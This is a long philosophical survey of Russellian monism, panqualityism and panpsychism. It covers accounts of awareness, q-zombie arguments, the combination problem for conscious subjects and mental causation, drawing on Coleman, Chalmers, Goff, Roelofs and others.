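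The reply shows that the critics need a further premise, that Mary could learn the protophenomenal truths from her books. But it doesn't show that the premise is false, because a property can be non-structural and still be easy to explain in black and white. Three properties that philosophers have proposed as the hidden nature of matter may be examples. In Thomas Aquinas's version of Aristotle's theory, a formless "prime matter" underlies the extension of bodies. Locke thought that solidity is what keeps two bodies from occupying the same place. Some contemporary philosophers propose causal powers that explain why, for instance, an electron would attract a nearby proton. If we can understand these properties at all, it does not seem to be by seeing colours, so Mary could presumably understand them in her room and still have no idea what red looks like.

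Alter's reply therefore protects the view only if some protophenomenal properties are more like redness, which people apparently have to see to understand. Even then, it concerns only how Mary could come to know such properties. If she fully understood all of them, she would still have to be able to infer from this that a person whose brain has them in the right arrangement is conscious, and Alter's reply gives no reason to think that she could.

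### Is the middle ground stable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions related objections by Brian Cutter, Marcelino Botin and Justin Mendelow. Cutter's 2019 paper is titled *Against the Middle Ground: Why Russellian Monism is Unstable*. The middle ground lies between physicalism and dualism, and it is unstable if the reasons for rejecting physicalism are also reasons to reject Russellian monism.

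Suppose someone gives up physicalism because she can conceive of the brain's structure without pain. If she can also conceive of protophenomenal properties without pain, consistency seems to require her to adopt dualism or panpsychism. If she replies that these properties necessitate pain in a way that nobody could work out, a physicalist can say the same about neurons, and she loses her reason for leaving physicalism.

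The two cases are not quite parallel, because we know what structure is but not what protophenomenal properties are. We therefore have less reason to trust what we seem to conceive about these properties, and someone can consistently hold the middle ground. But the zombie argument applies in full to her position once she says what the properties are, as panqualityists do.

### Redness that nobody experiences

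Panqualityists hold that the intrinsic properties of basic physical things are qualities such as redness, which can exist without anyone experiencing them. Sam Coleman, the view's best-known contemporary defender, describes these qualities as unexperienced qualia in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016). On this view, the redness you are aware of when you look at a ripe tomato could exist without anyone being aware of it.

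Many philosophers find the idea of qualities that nobody experiences incoherent. In *A Panqualityist Manifesto*, Coleman replies that it is part of a familiar theory of perception. Naive realists believe that the redness we experience when we see a tomato belongs to the tomato itself and does not vanish when everyone's eyes are closed, so they believe in redness that nobody experiences. This is a good reply for colours but a weaker one for pains, since few people think that the ache of a burn exists when nobody feels it.

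Panqualityism has some advantages over vaguer forms of panprotopsychism. According to Mihálik (2020), in *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap*, it specifies what the protophenomenal properties are and why they matter for consciousness. Panqualityists also do not have to explain how red could come from ingredients with no quality, because they hold that every quality is either basic or a mixture of basic ones, as purple paint is a mixture of red and blue. And because they hold that qualities can exist without anyone experiencing them, they do not have to explain how many small subjects combine into a large one.

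Coleman also argues that panpsychists cannot make sense of the unconscious mind. A migraine can last for days without the sufferer always feeling it, and a pain can wake someone who did not feel it while asleep. Coleman thinks the painful quality exists throughout, but the person is aware of it only some of the time. He doubts that any mental state could be unconscious if everything in the brain consisted of experiences. Strawson has compared unconscious states to music on a CD, but Coleman objects that a CD contains no music, only something that can produce it.

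A panpsychist could answer that the particles in an unfelt migraine have their own experiences, but that these are not part of the person's experience. Strawson says much the same about stones. A sceptic could also say that the migraine's cause lasts for days while the pain comes and goes. Introspection cannot decide the matter, because we never introspect a quality we are unaware of. Coleman says that concluding from this that all qualities are conscious would be like a cat concluding that milk exists only in its bowl.

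### Two accounts of seeing red

If redness can exist without anyone being aware of it, panqualityists have to say what awareness is. Most want to explain it by how things are arranged in the brain, because a panqualityist who also treats awareness as basic comes close to panpsychism. Two accounts of this kind describe the woman looking at a ripe tomato quite differently.

Coleman starts from David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in that state. Rosenthal thinks this higher thought represents the state, whereas Coleman thinks it quotes the state. The sentence "Jim wrote 'cat' in his notebook" presents the word itself, rather than an animal, by containing the word. Similarly, the woman's higher thought contains the state that has the red quality. Mihálik compares the thought to the frame around the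 Mona Lisa, which displays the painting without adding to it. Quotation explains why the redness seems so directly present to her, since her thought contains the state that has it.

Because the thought literally contains the red quality, the quality must be in the woman's brain. Rosenberg (2023), in *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism*, objects that brains are pink and grey, and that part of her brain would have to turn red whenever she saw a tomato and green whenever she saw grass. Coleman's defenders can answer, as Russell would have, that the pinkish look is in the brain of whoever is looking at her brain and is no evidence against red in hers. Rosenberg grants that this answer is coherent, but thinks it gives up too much of what we ordinarily believe about colours.

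On Rosenberg's account, the red belongs to the tomato. The woman is aware of it because her brain represents red as being present, in the way distinctive of conscious perception. Rosenberg does not commit to an account of what that way is. The theory is first-order because she represents the tomato and its colour, and needs no further thought about her own mental state. Rosenberg counts it in the theory's favour that when we try to attend to an experience of a tomato, we end up attending to the tomato. Rosenberg notes that Cutter, the critic of the middle ground, defended a similar view of colours in 2018.

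Mihálik dismissed first-order accounts partly because they reduce experience to representation, whereas panqualityists think qualities are irreducible. Rosenberg replies that only the relation of being aware of a quality is reducible. A debt to an immaterial soul would consist of ordinary financial arrangements, even though the creditor was immaterial. Likewise, being aware of red can consist in representing red, while red itself remains basic. The representation does not have to be red, just as a thought about a golden mountain does not have to be "wrapped in gold leaf".

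The two accounts also differ about hallucinations. If the woman hallucinates a tomato, Coleman can say that her brain contains red as usual. Rosenberg has to say that she represents red although there may be none in front of her. What her experience is like then doesn't depend on the quality being present, which weakens the case that qualities are needed to explain experience. Rosenberg answers that a brain may be able to represent red only if red exists somewhere at some time. Rosenberg also puts colour back on the tomato, which brings back the problem of conflicting appearances that led Russell to remove it.

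| Question about the woman | Coleman's quotational account | Rosenberg's first-order account |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the red that she sees? | In her brain | On the tomato |
| What makes her aware of it? | One of her thoughts contains the red state, as a sentence contains a quoted word | Her brain represents red as present, in the right way |
| What if she hallucinates? | There is red in her brain as before | She represents red although it may be absent |
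| What is hard to explain? | Why containing a quality would make her aware of it | Why representing a quality would involve any experience |

### From a quality to awareness of it

Chalmers's objection to any account of this type is that no arrangement of qualities necessitates that someone is aware of them. His argument uses a qualitative zombie, or q-zombie. The woman's q-zombie twin has the same brain structure, the same qualities, including the red, and the same higher thoughts in the functional sense, but she is aware of nothing. If we can conceive of her, and if what we can conceive is possible, then qualities and structure together are not enough for consciousness.

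Chalmers thinks q-zombies are conceivable because he holds that awareness has a feel of its own and that no purely functional state can account for a feel. Coleman answers that awareness doesn't feel like anything. When he attends to his awareness of red, he finds only red, just as a television viewer sees the scene and not the camera. He thinks we infer that we are aware from the fact that qualities are present to us.

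Coleman also argues that awareness could not have such a feel. If the feel of being aware of red has nothing red about it, we could not recognise it as awareness of red. If it does include red, the woman should find red in her experience twice, once as the colour of the tomato and once in the feel of her awareness. Neither Coleman nor Mihálik finds this doubling. Other philosophers disagree about what introspection reveals. Uriah Kriegel, for example, holds that even the simplest experience of blue includes a faint awareness of that experience. Mihálik concludes that Chalmers's premise is too controversial to refute panqualityism.

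Coleman goes further and says he doesn't know what someone who claims to conceive of a q-zombie could be conceiving of, because the q-zombie has every quality that we have. This is harder to accept, because Coleman himself distinguishes a migraine that someone feels from the same migraine when nobody feels it, and he thinks the painful quality is there in both cases. So he can't say that we understand only differences in quality. The q-zombie lacks whatever a sufferer gains when she starts to feel the migraine. Coleman can still reply that she gains the higher thought, which the q-zombie also has. The dispute is then about whether the higher thought is enough for someone to feel the migraine.

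Mihálik, adapting an objection from Joseph Levine, argues that the physical presence of a quality inside a thought does not explain why the quality is intimately present to the person. The argument does not assume that awareness has a feel. A person can be aware that a friend has a younger sister without ever having met her, which Mihálik calls weak awareness. A woman experiencing red has strong awareness of it, because the red is present to her in a much more intimate way. Other things are physically present in her thoughts too, such as the chemistry of her neurons, and she is not aware of them. We can therefore conceive of a twin whose thoughts contain the same red but who is not strongly aware of it.

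Rosenberg agrees with this criticism of Coleman's account but thinks the first-order account escapes it. He illustrates the difference with a reel of colour film. We would not expect a projectionist to see the film's colours because he stuck a label on the reel saying that the film is now showing, but we would expect him to see them if he projected it. Representing red in the right way is supposed to be like projecting the film.

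The analogy makes Rosenberg's account look better than it is, because the projectionist is already conscious and only needs the film in front of him. The account is supposed to explain how anyone becomes conscious of anything. Representation alone does not explain this, since the printed word "red" represents red and the page experiences nothing. Most of the explanation therefore depends on what "in the right way" means. Rosenberg mentions Michael Tye's proposal that the content must be, among other things, non-conceptual and poised, which roughly means ready to affect what the person believes. A critic can ask why content of that kind would involve experience. Rosenberg sees no gap here, but admits that there is little to say to someone who does, and that the dispute probably cannot be resolved.

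Traditional neutral monists would agree with Chalmers that a red patch by itself involves no awareness, but they identify awareness with the patch's causal relations to the other events in the bundle that makes up a person. If this identity holds, awareness does not emerge from those relations in any objectionable sense, just as a ball's rolling does not emerge in such a sense from the motion of its particles.

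But saying that awareness consists in the relations does not show that it does. A physicalist who says that pain is a set of functions also asserts an identity without showing it, and Chalmers rejects the claim for that reason. The neutral monist is better off in one way, because red is among her elements and she does not have to make it up from relations among colourless things. This may be enough for someone who thinks that the hard problem is about red itself, such as Coleman, who thinks that the original zombie argument gets most of its force from qualities. But Chalmers, in a 2018 paper that Mihálik quotes, locates the core of the problem in the way we experience qualities, not in redness or painfulness as such.

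### What a defender must show

Anyone who holds that consciousness has a non-conscious basis has to name the basic properties and describe their arrangement in a person's brain without mentioning experience or awareness. They must then show that someone who fully understood this account could work out, by reasoning alone, that the person is conscious. A panqualityist must show that the person would be strongly aware of a quality such as red, and not just that the person's brain carries information about it.

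Goff calls a term transparent if it reveals what the property it refers to is. With this notion, the test is whether the truths about consciousness would follow from a complete description of the basis in transparent terms. Panprotopsychists say that they would. Many physicalists hold that the basis necessitates these truths, but that they would not follow even from this description. A panprotopsychist whose derivation fails the test therefore has no clear reason to prefer her view to this kind of physicalism.

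So far nobody has passed the test. Mihálik considers two ways panqualityists could avoid it by no longer trying to reduce awareness. They could suppose that each quality comes with a little "proto-awareness", which adds up to full awareness in the right organisation, but then we need to know which organisation is right, and why. Or they could say that awareness simply emerges in complex systems of qualities. They would then give up the explanation they promised and have few advantages over those who say consciousness emerges from ordinary matter.

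### Does dual-aspect monism avoid the question?

Dual-aspect monists hold that the mental side of reality does not reduce to anything else. If they are right, they don't have to derive experience from something that lacks it, so neither the revenge argument nor the q-zombie shows that a derivation has failed. The remaining question is what they have to accept instead.

For dual-aspect monism, the answer depends on what the mental side is like outside brains. If an electron's mental side includes some experience, then consciousness comes from something already conscious, and the answer is the same as panpsychism's. If it includes none, the dual-aspect monist has to explain how experience arises from a mental side without it, which is the question she hoped to avoid. If only brains have a mental side, she has to explain why it appears there and nowhere else.

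Atmanspacher's version of dual-aspect monism, on which an undivided neutral reality splits into mind and matter, faces the same problem. The neutral reality is not conscious, so consciousness still comes from something that lacks it. Since he holds that mind does not reduce to the neutral reality, he does not expect to explain experience in terms of it. He therefore has to accept as basic what neutral monists try to explain. Dualists do something similar when they add laws linking brains to experience. Dual-aspect monists can at least claim that mind and matter have one source, but this does not explain why one of them is conscious.

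### What would settle the point

A single successful derivation of consciousness from something non-conscious would settle the question in favour of the neutral monists and panprotopsychists, and would refute Strawson's claim that experience cannot come from anything non-experiential. The derivation would have to make consciousness as unsurprising, given its basis, as liquidity is given the behaviour of molecules. Panpsychists can't settle the question in their favour by refuting proposals one at a time, because even if Coleman's and Rosenberg's accounts both fail, some other non-conscious property might still give rise to consciousness. They would need a general argument against all such proposals, and the best they have is Strawson's intuition about emergence.

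Experiments would be of limited help. Neuroscientists might discover exactly what changes in the brain when a person starts to feel a migraine she had been ignoring. Panqualityists would then know which arrangement to look at, and the discovery could refute a particular account of awareness, for example if people felt pains without having any higher thought about them. But panpsychists and dualists could accept the same discovery, since all sides expect experience to go with particular brain processes.

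People may also disagree about whether a proposed derivation succeeds, as Rosenberg and Mihálik already do about representation. If two people understand a proposal equally well, and one thinks it explains awareness while the other can still conceive of the q-zombie, neither has an obvious way to show that the other is mistaken. A better account of awareness might remove the disagreement, as chemistry did for water. Until someone produces one, a panprotopsychist can reasonably hope for a derivation but can't claim to have explained consciousness.

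## How one conscious subject could be made up

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. He thought it obvious that however closely the men stood, and however hard each thought of his word, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence. He also imagined packing a hundred feelings together. Each would stay "shut in its own skin", and any consciousness of the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling that nobody could have deduced from the others.

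Panpsychists have to explain how the experiences of countless particles could make up the single experience of a woman looking at a tomato. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. In *Combination for Panpsychists*, Coleman argues that leaving it unexplained would be fatal to panpsychism, because the view's appeal is its promise to explain how minds arise.

Some panpsychists avoid the problem by supposing that a law of nature produces a new subject whenever particles come together in certain ways. This view, emergent panpsychism, adds much the same kind of law as dualism does. The problem mainly affects constitutive panpsychists, who hold that the particles' experiences ground ours.

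Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016), divides the problem into three, which the woman and her tomato can illustrate:

- **Subjects.** Someone is seeing the tomato. How do many small subjects make up this one?
- **Qualities.** She sees red, which differs from the green of the stalk and the smell of the leaves. How do the particles' qualities, which are probably few, yield so many?
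- **Structure.** The red patch sits in the middle of her visual field, with the table below it. How does this layout come from an arrangement of particles that looks nothing like it?

Chalmers warns that an answer to one of these questions may not help with the others, and that separate answers may not be compatible.

### Why small subjects do not seem to add up

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* (2016), Goff returns to his earlier example of seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum. We can easily conceive of these seven without an eighth who sees white. By contrast, Goff had claimed that nobody could coherently conceive of seven stacked Lego bricks without a Lego tower.

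He later decided that this contrast was not quite right, because someone can coherently deny that the bricks make up any further thing. James took this view of everything. He thought that water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, and that combinations exist only for an onlooker or in their effects on other things. Few philosophers agree, so his view gives panpsychists little to worry about.

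Goff now locates the difference in what follows from conceiving these things. He thinks that whatever we can conceive is possible, provided that we completely understand what we are conceiving. We do not completely understand Lego, because nobody can work out by reflection which atoms its plastic consists of. But when the woman attends to her pain, she grasps what it is to feel that way. Goff builds this contrast into an argument against panpsychism:

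1. For any group of subjects with certain experiences, it is conceivable that they exist without any further subject.
2. If we conceive of something using only transparent concepts, which reveal what they refer to, then it is possible.
3. Our concepts of experiences are transparent.
4. So any group of subjects could exist without any further subject.
5. So no group of subjects can account for the existence of a further subject.
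6. So panpsychism is false.

Many physicalists would reject the third step, but panpsychists usually rely on something like the second and third steps when they argue against physicalism. Chalmers gives a related argument that also covers the physical relations among the small subjects. We seem able to conceive of a panpsychist zombie whose particles have the same physical properties and tiny experiences as the woman's, but who has no experience of seeing the tomato.

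### Phenomenal bonding

Goff accepts his own argument as far as the fourth step, which implies only that small subjects do not make up a larger one merely by existing. Likewise, engine parts make up an engine only when someone connects them in the right way. Goff suggests that a relation he calls phenomenal bonding produces a further subject whenever subjects stand in it.

He admits that nobody has a transparent concept of this relation, but thinks we should expect this. Physicists describe only the mathematical and causal structure of relations, and introspection gives each of us access to only one subject, so nobody can introspect a relation between two. He thinks we should believe in the relation anyway, because the simplicity of panpsychism makes that view likely enough to be true.

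As it stands, Goff's proposal resembles Howell's schmair, the chair that makes zombies conscious, because Goff identifies the phenomenal bonding relation by the result he wants to explain. He has some independent support for it. Physicists describe distances only mathematically, so spatial relations may well have a hidden nature too, and phenomenal bonding might be that nature.

Chalmers considers bonding one of the more promising answers, but asks which particles it would join. A natural candidate for the bonding relation is co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as seeing the tomato and smelling it. If one experience is co-conscious with a second, and the second with a third, then the first seems to be co-conscious with the third. If co-consciousness underlies distance or causation, which connect particles everywhere, the chain would run through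 the whole universe and produce a single giant subject. If co-consciousness does not carry over, each linked pair of particles might make up its own subject, and none of these would be much like a human being. Panpsychists need a relation that joins particles only within the woman's brain, but no basic physical relation seems to do this.

Goff raises a difficulty for the common-sense answer that particles form a subject only when they form an organism. There is no precise moment at which an egg and a sperm become an organism, or a living body becomes a corpse, so it would sometimes be indeterminate whether a subject existed. Vagueness about whether a man is tall is harmless, because we could draw the line at six feet or at six feet one and have never chosen. It is much harder to say where the alternative lines for consciousness would fall. A more extreme answer is that every collection of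 particles forms a subject, including the particles of one person's nose, another person's teeth and the planet Venus taken together.

Goff's solution is also more limited than it first appears. He argues elsewhere against constitutive panpsychism, and thinks the combination problem is insoluble for it. Here he defends the broader claim that the experiences and bonds of particles could intelligibly produce ours. He compares this to God willing that there be light, where the light follows from the willing but does not consist of it. On this view human experience is over and above the experiences of particles, which is less than many panpsychists hoped for.

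### Coleman's seven points of view

Goff argues that we cannot see how subjects could combine. In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman goes further and argues that they could not. He holds that things combine only if they survive in the product. When hydrogen and oxygen atoms form water, they change by sharing electrons, but they all remain in the molecule, and removing one would destroy it.

Coleman thinks that to be a subject is to have a point of view, a private sphere of experiences to which no other subject has access. Suppose that seven particles, each with its own point of view, come together. There are three possible results:

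- **One subject remains.** At least six points of view have ceased to exist, which Coleman compares to "a fight to the death".
- **Seven subjects remain.** They have not become one, even if all seven now have exactly similar experiences.
- **An eighth subject appears alongside the seven.** It may experience all their colours together, but it has a further point of view of its own.

Constitutive panpsychists want something like the third result, except that the eighth subject consists of the other seven. Coleman replies that one of the seven experiences only red, whereas the eighth never experiences red without other colours. He concludes that the eighth's point of view does not contain the others.

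This reply may wrongly assume that the particle that sees only red is aware that blue is missing. Perhaps its experience is just red, and the eighth subject has that same experience together with six others. The question then is whether two subjects can have one and the same experience.

### Sharing experiences

Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, defends the possibility that two subjects can share an experience. People think of experiences as private because one person cannot feel another's pain, however much they sympathise. Roelofs proposes that privacy holds only between subjects that do not overlap. A woman and her neighbour have no parts in common, but a part of her brain is also a part of her. An experience in that part could therefore belong to both the part and the woman, much as a dent in a car door is also a dent in the car.

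Roelofs has to explain how one subject could contain other subjects, which takes more than one experience containing others. The woman's present experience includes a visual experience, but hardly anyone thinks there is a further subject who has only the visual part. Roelofs points out that physicalists need to consider subjects within subjects too. If a whole brain is conscious, a physicalist should be able to say whether each hemisphere is also conscious, and how a human being's consciousness relates to that of her head.

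Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the small subjects having their experiences without the whole having them. If the whole must have them anyway, this is a brute necessity of the kind panpsychists refuse to accept from physicalists.

Roelofs later answered that a whole is not an additional thing over and above its parts. David Lewis, who held a similar view, said that someone who lists all the cats and then lists the group of cats as well is double counting. If the woman just is her particles, arranged in a certain way, it is less surprising that she has their experiences.

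But this makes it too easy for a whole to have experiences, since the same reasoning applies to galaxies and crowds. Roelofs accepts that anyone who explains a whole's consciousness by that of its parts must explain why galaxies and crowds do not seem conscious. This could be partly because their experiences are not unified. On Roelofs's account, each experience in a unified field gives some indication of the others, much as seeing the front of a tomato includes a sense of its unseen back. The twelve men lack this unity because nothing in one man's thought of his word indicates the other words. Roelofs also suggests that phenomenal unity is the inner nature of at least one basic physical relation, which raises Chalmers's question again of where the unity stops.

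Siddharth S, in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?* (2024), argues that this discussion skips a prior question. Before asking how parts would have to be related to make up a subject, one has to show that a subject could be made of parts at all. Human subjects seem to be private, and each seems to be a single thing regardless of how anyone groups or describes it. Since ours is the only kind of subjectivity we know directly, Siddharth thinks that anyone who rejects these appearances needs a positive account of what a composite subject is.

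The existing proposals fail by this standard. Goff and Roelofs defend shared experiences but say that they "cannot positively establish the possibility or actuality of mental sharing". Miller, another defender of bonding, suggests that we already know by introspection what it is for two subjects to be co-conscious, because our own parts are subjects. Siddharth replies that this assumes composite subjects exist. Appealing to a basic law of nature that joins small subjects together does not help either, since no law could bring about something incoherent.

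Siddharth concedes that there is no rigorous defence of the claim that subjects are always unified and private. The everyday evidence for privacy also concerns subjects who do not overlap, such as the woman and her neighbour, so it tells us little about a subject and its parts. Panpsychists still can't easily dismiss how subjects seem, because they rely on how experience seems when they reject physicalism. Defenders of sharing have shown at most that the usual reasons for calling it impossible are weaker than they look.

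### Subjects that give way to one

Panpsychists could instead accept Coleman's first result and say that the small subjects cease to exist when the large one appears. Seager calls this combinatorial infusion. It avoids having many subjects in one place and explains why the woman notices no smaller minds within her.

Coleman compares combining several subjects into one to melting several gold ingots into a single block. The block's mass is predictable because masses add. But a subject is essentially separate from other subjects, and it would have to lose this separateness to combine with them. He concludes that the new subject would be radically emergent.

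Chalmers adds that if the small subjects no longer exist, the woman's experience cannot consist of them, although they may have caused it. And if experiences are the hidden natures of particles, the particles would have to stop existing too. Something like this happens to entangled particles, which have only a joint state, so the woman's experience could be the nature of one large entangled system in her brain. But brains do not seem to contain stable entanglement on that scale, and on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the entangled system is the entire universe.

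According to Chalmers, Nagel has suggested a protoconscious version in conversation. An isolated particle's protophenomenal properties would determine a subject of its own, but within the right kind of complex system they would help to determine a single subject of the whole system. Chalmers notes the odd consequence that two exactly similar systems could differ in whether they are conscious, because one of them is part of something larger.

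### A few qualities and a great many experiences

Physicists need only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge. If one quality underlies each of them, there can be only a few basic qualities. Yet the woman can tell apart a huge number of shades, as well as sounds, smells and tastes. Chalmers calls this the palette problem.

How qualities mix at all is probably harder to explain than the number of experiences, because a few ingredients in varying amounts can yield a great many mixtures. Coleman once compared the process to mixing paint and so saw no serious difficulty. Chalmers allows that something both red and white in the same place would be pink, but a red thing beside a white thing does not make anything pink, and separate particles are more like things side by side.

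In his 2016 paper, Coleman adds a worry he finds in the Roman poet Lucretius. A perfumer starts with an oil that has no smell, so that it won't taint the perfume. Likewise, if basic things have fixed qualities, those qualities should show up in whatever those things make up, but a pink patch contains no patch of red. Coleman also asks which qualities we could rearrange to get first the smell of roses and then the sight of a blue sky. Goff says that the experiences of mint and of red have nothing in common.

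Roelofs replies that we may fail to recognise the ingredients. We notice that orange is reddish because we have also seen red by itself, but nobody has experienced a particle's quality by itself. Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, doubts the example. Orange may resemble red because the two are close in hue, even if orange contains no red.

Alternatively, the basic qualities might already include every colour, sound and smell. This removes the need for mixing, but there are far fewer basic properties in physics than there are such qualities. Either most of the qualities would have no effects, or each basic physical property would have many different qualities underlying it in different places, and the world would be enormously complicated even though the laws of physics are simple.

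Nobody can rule out a small set of suitable qualities. Suppose Mary, in her black-and-white room, could somehow learn what it is like to be a quark. Chalmers thinks we know too little about what a quark's experience would be like to say whether she could then work out what red looks like.

### A visual field and a brain

The woman sees a round red patch above a brown surface. In her brain, different areas process colour and shape, and no group of neurons is arranged like the kitchen scene. Panpsychists usually think the experiences of particles have the structure that physics describes. Mass comes in degrees, for example, so whatever underlies mass must come in degrees too. If such experiences combine the way particles make up a brain, we should expect the result to be structured like a brain rather than like the kitchen scene. Chalmers considers this one of the stronger arguments against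 panpsychism and the protoconsciousness view.

Some parts of the brain contain rough maps of the visual field, but Chalmers thinks these maps are too unlike the visual field to solve the problem. A naive realist could say that the woman experiences the structure of the kitchen itself, but it would then be hard to explain illusions and hallucinations.

Chalmers thinks the best answer is his earlier proposal that experience shares the structure of information in the brain. But this information is only one of many patterns in the brain, and a rather arbitrary one in terms of physics. Panpsychists would have to explain why tiny experiences combine according to this pattern rather than the arrangement of the brain's matter. A law of nature could make them combine this way, but panpsychists who rely on such a law no longer explain human experience by what it consists of.

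### What introspection does not show

The red patch looks smooth to the woman, and she does not notice billions of tiny experiences in it, however carefully she attends. Panpsychists cannot simply answer that introspection is mistaken, because a physicalist could then say that introspection is also mistaken when pain seems to be more than neurons firing.

In *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion* (2020), Roelofs separates several arguments that are conflated. One is that experience must be smooth because it appears smooth, whereas panpsychists think it is particulate. Another is that introspection would reveal the parts if there were any. These arguments need different answers, since failing to notice parts is not the same as noticing that there are none. Roelofs looks for a claim about introspection strong enough to defeat physicalism but too weak to defeat panpsychism.

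Chalmers distinguishes the nature of an experience from whatever makes up a particular instance of it. Someone can know what a square is without knowing whether the one in front of her is made of ink or chalk. Introspection might likewise reveal what it is to see red without revealing what makes up her experience of seeing it. This is a good reply to the objection from introspection, but panpsychists still have to show that the tiny experiences would guarantee the larger one.

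### Does everyone have this problem?

Mendelovici argues that philosophers of every kind already have to explain how mental things combine. The woman sees and smells the tomato together, but nobody has either of these experiences together with her neighbour's toothache. Her experiences of red and roundness must also be related in the right way for her to see a red round thing. Thoughts raise a similar question, because the thought that Lisa loves Sally differs from the thought that Sally loves Lisa, although both have the same ingredients.

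Mendelovici suggests treating a subject as nothing more than a set of unified experiences. On this view, once experiences are unified, there is a subject who has them, so there is no separate question of where a new subject comes from. Panpsychists usually think the smaller subjects survive, whereas in the ordinary case we normally assume that only the woman has her experience of red. Mendelovici replies that panpsychists can deny that the smaller subjects survive, as Seager does. Alternatively, everyone could allow that some smaller subject also experiences the woman's red by itself. The woman's own experience doesn't show whether this is so.

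Mendelovici is less confident about simple qualities. If red is simple, it has no ingredients, yet panpsychists who start with a few basic qualities need it to come from other qualities. She compares this to wine tasting, where tasters gradually become able to have experiences that build on the ones they could already have. But a dualist or a physicalist can say that training causes a new experience without saying that the new experience is made up of the old ones. So this part of the problem does look specific to panpsychism.

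Rival views share this problem, but that does not show that panpsychists can solve it. Dualists can add a law that unifies experiences, whereas constitutive panpsychists have promised to do without such laws. Mendelovici proposes that we are ignorant of key facts about how mental things combine. This may be true, but Stoljar defends physicalism in a similar way, and panpsychists who appeal to our ignorance have less reason to object when physicalists do the same.

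### Starting from the whole

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious and that human experiences derive from its experience. They do not have to explain how small subjects combine into a large one, but they do have to explain how one subject could yield many. Chalmers calls this the decomposition problem and thinks it is just as hard as the combination problem.

In the reverse of James's example, one mind thinks a whole sentence, and we have to derive from it twelve people who each think of one word and know nothing of the rest. Similarly, if the universe experiences the woman's red and her neighbour's toothache together, we have to explain why the two people are unaware of each other's experiences. Calling the woman's experience a part of the universe's experience is not enough, because her visual experience is a part of her total experience and has no subject of its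 own. We also need to explain why some parts of an experience have their own subjects and others do not.

A cosmopsychist could say that the woman is identical to the universe. But then her neighbour is too, so they are a single subject with the same experiences. Chalmers also considers a version on which much of the universe's consciousness is hidden from each of us, but thinks this makes us separate subjects again. One could avoid both building subjects from smaller ones and dividing a larger one by holding that consciousness at each level is independent of the others. Jennifer McWeeny attributes this view to the seventeenth-century philosopher Margaret Cavendish. The view is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that everything depends, at least weakly, on what happens in physics.

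Atmanspacher's dual-aspect monism also starts from an undivided whole, but one that is neither mental nor physical. He therefore does not have to explain how one mind could contain others, or how the woman's red and her neighbour's toothache could be experienced together and yet apart. He still has to explain why the whole gives rise to many minds, rather than just to mind and matter. He models the division of the whole as symmetry breaking, but this does not explain why the boundaries of a mind fall where they do.

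He might appeal to the fact that brains are separate physical objects, but so are neurons and pairs of brains. We would still need to know why the woman's brain corresponds to one subject when a single neuron, or her brain together with her neighbour's, apparently does not.

### Which view has the lighter burden?

| View | Subjects | Qualities | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism, from the parts up | Small subjects must make up a larger one or give way to it | A few must blend into many, or there must be many that physics has no use for | Experience must follow the brain's information and not its physical layout |
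| Panpsychism about the cosmos | One subject must yield many | The universe's qualities must yield ours | A universal experience must yield small, local ones |
| Panprotopsychism | There are no small subjects to combine, but a subject must come from things that are not subjects | Much the same as for panpsychism | Much the same as for panpsychism |
| Neutral monism | A subject is a group of elements, and something must make it one group | Colours and sounds can be among the elements, but there may then be too many to match physics | Mach and James can appeal to the structure of the things seen, whereas Russell, who put the elements in the brain, cannot |
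| Dual-aspect monism, from the whole down | There is no mind to divide, but the whole must yield many minds | Nobody has derived particular qualities from the neutral whole | Both sides come from one source, which does not yet explain why they differ in structure |

Coleman thinks this comparison should persuade panpsychists to become neutral monists. They can keep the claim that basic things have qualities and give up the claim that basic things are subjects. They would then have to explain how subjects arise from things that are not subjects. Coleman regards that problem as unsolved, but he thinks combining subjects is incoherent.

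The exchange is clearly worthwhile if he is right about the incoherence. This is much less clear if experiences can belong to more than one subject, because panpsychists would already have subjects at the fundamental level, while neutral monists would still have to explain how subjects arise. Chalmers does not find panqualityism obviously more promising than panpsychism on any of the three questions.

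Neutral monists who treat the self as a bundle also face the question about boundaries. Russell identified the woman's mind by the way her past experiences affect her present ones. Such causal connections can be stronger or weaker, and some run between people, as when she tells her neighbour about the tomato. Neutral monists can accept that the edges of a mind are vague, like the edges of a cloud. This is easier for them than for panpsychists, who usually think there is always a definite answer to whether a subject exists. But it is still hard to believe that there could be no definite answer to whether anyone is in pain.

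## Does consciousness cause anything on these views?

A woman picks up a pan by its metal handle, feels a burning pain, and puts the pan down a second later. Her slow response is a better test of whether pain causes behaviour than a quick jerk of the hand, which is a spinal reflex and can begin before any pain is felt. She would say that she let go because it hurt. Epiphenomenalists must say she is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James compared consciousness on their view to a shadow that accompanies a traveller without affecting his steps.

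Even if her pain helps to move the hand, she may be wrong to think it does so because of how it feels. A red brick can break a window, but not because it is red. Howell (2014) uses this example in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation* to separate the question of whether the pain is a cause from the question of whether its feel makes it one.

### Quiddities as part of the physical cause

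The signal that makes her let go depends on charged particles. Sodium ions enter a nerve cell partly because the inside of the cell is negatively charged, and physics describes charge only as a disposition to attract and repel. Russellian monists, who think that the quiddities that underlie such dispositions also help to make up consciousness, can compare charge to fragility. A vase breaks because it is fragile, and also because of the molecular structure that makes it fragile, and these explanations don't compete. In the same way, the quiddity that underlies charge contributes to whatever charge does. If such quiddities, suitably arranged, make up the woman's pain, then her pain consists of things that help to move her hand.

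Panpsychists and panprotopsychists can both give this account, and it keeps causal closure. Every physical event still has a sufficient cause among the dispositions physics describes, and ions move as the equations predict. Howell points out that the dispositions are inadequate in another sense, since they could not exist without something beneath them. But ignoring the quiddities would not make any of a physicist's predictions wrong.

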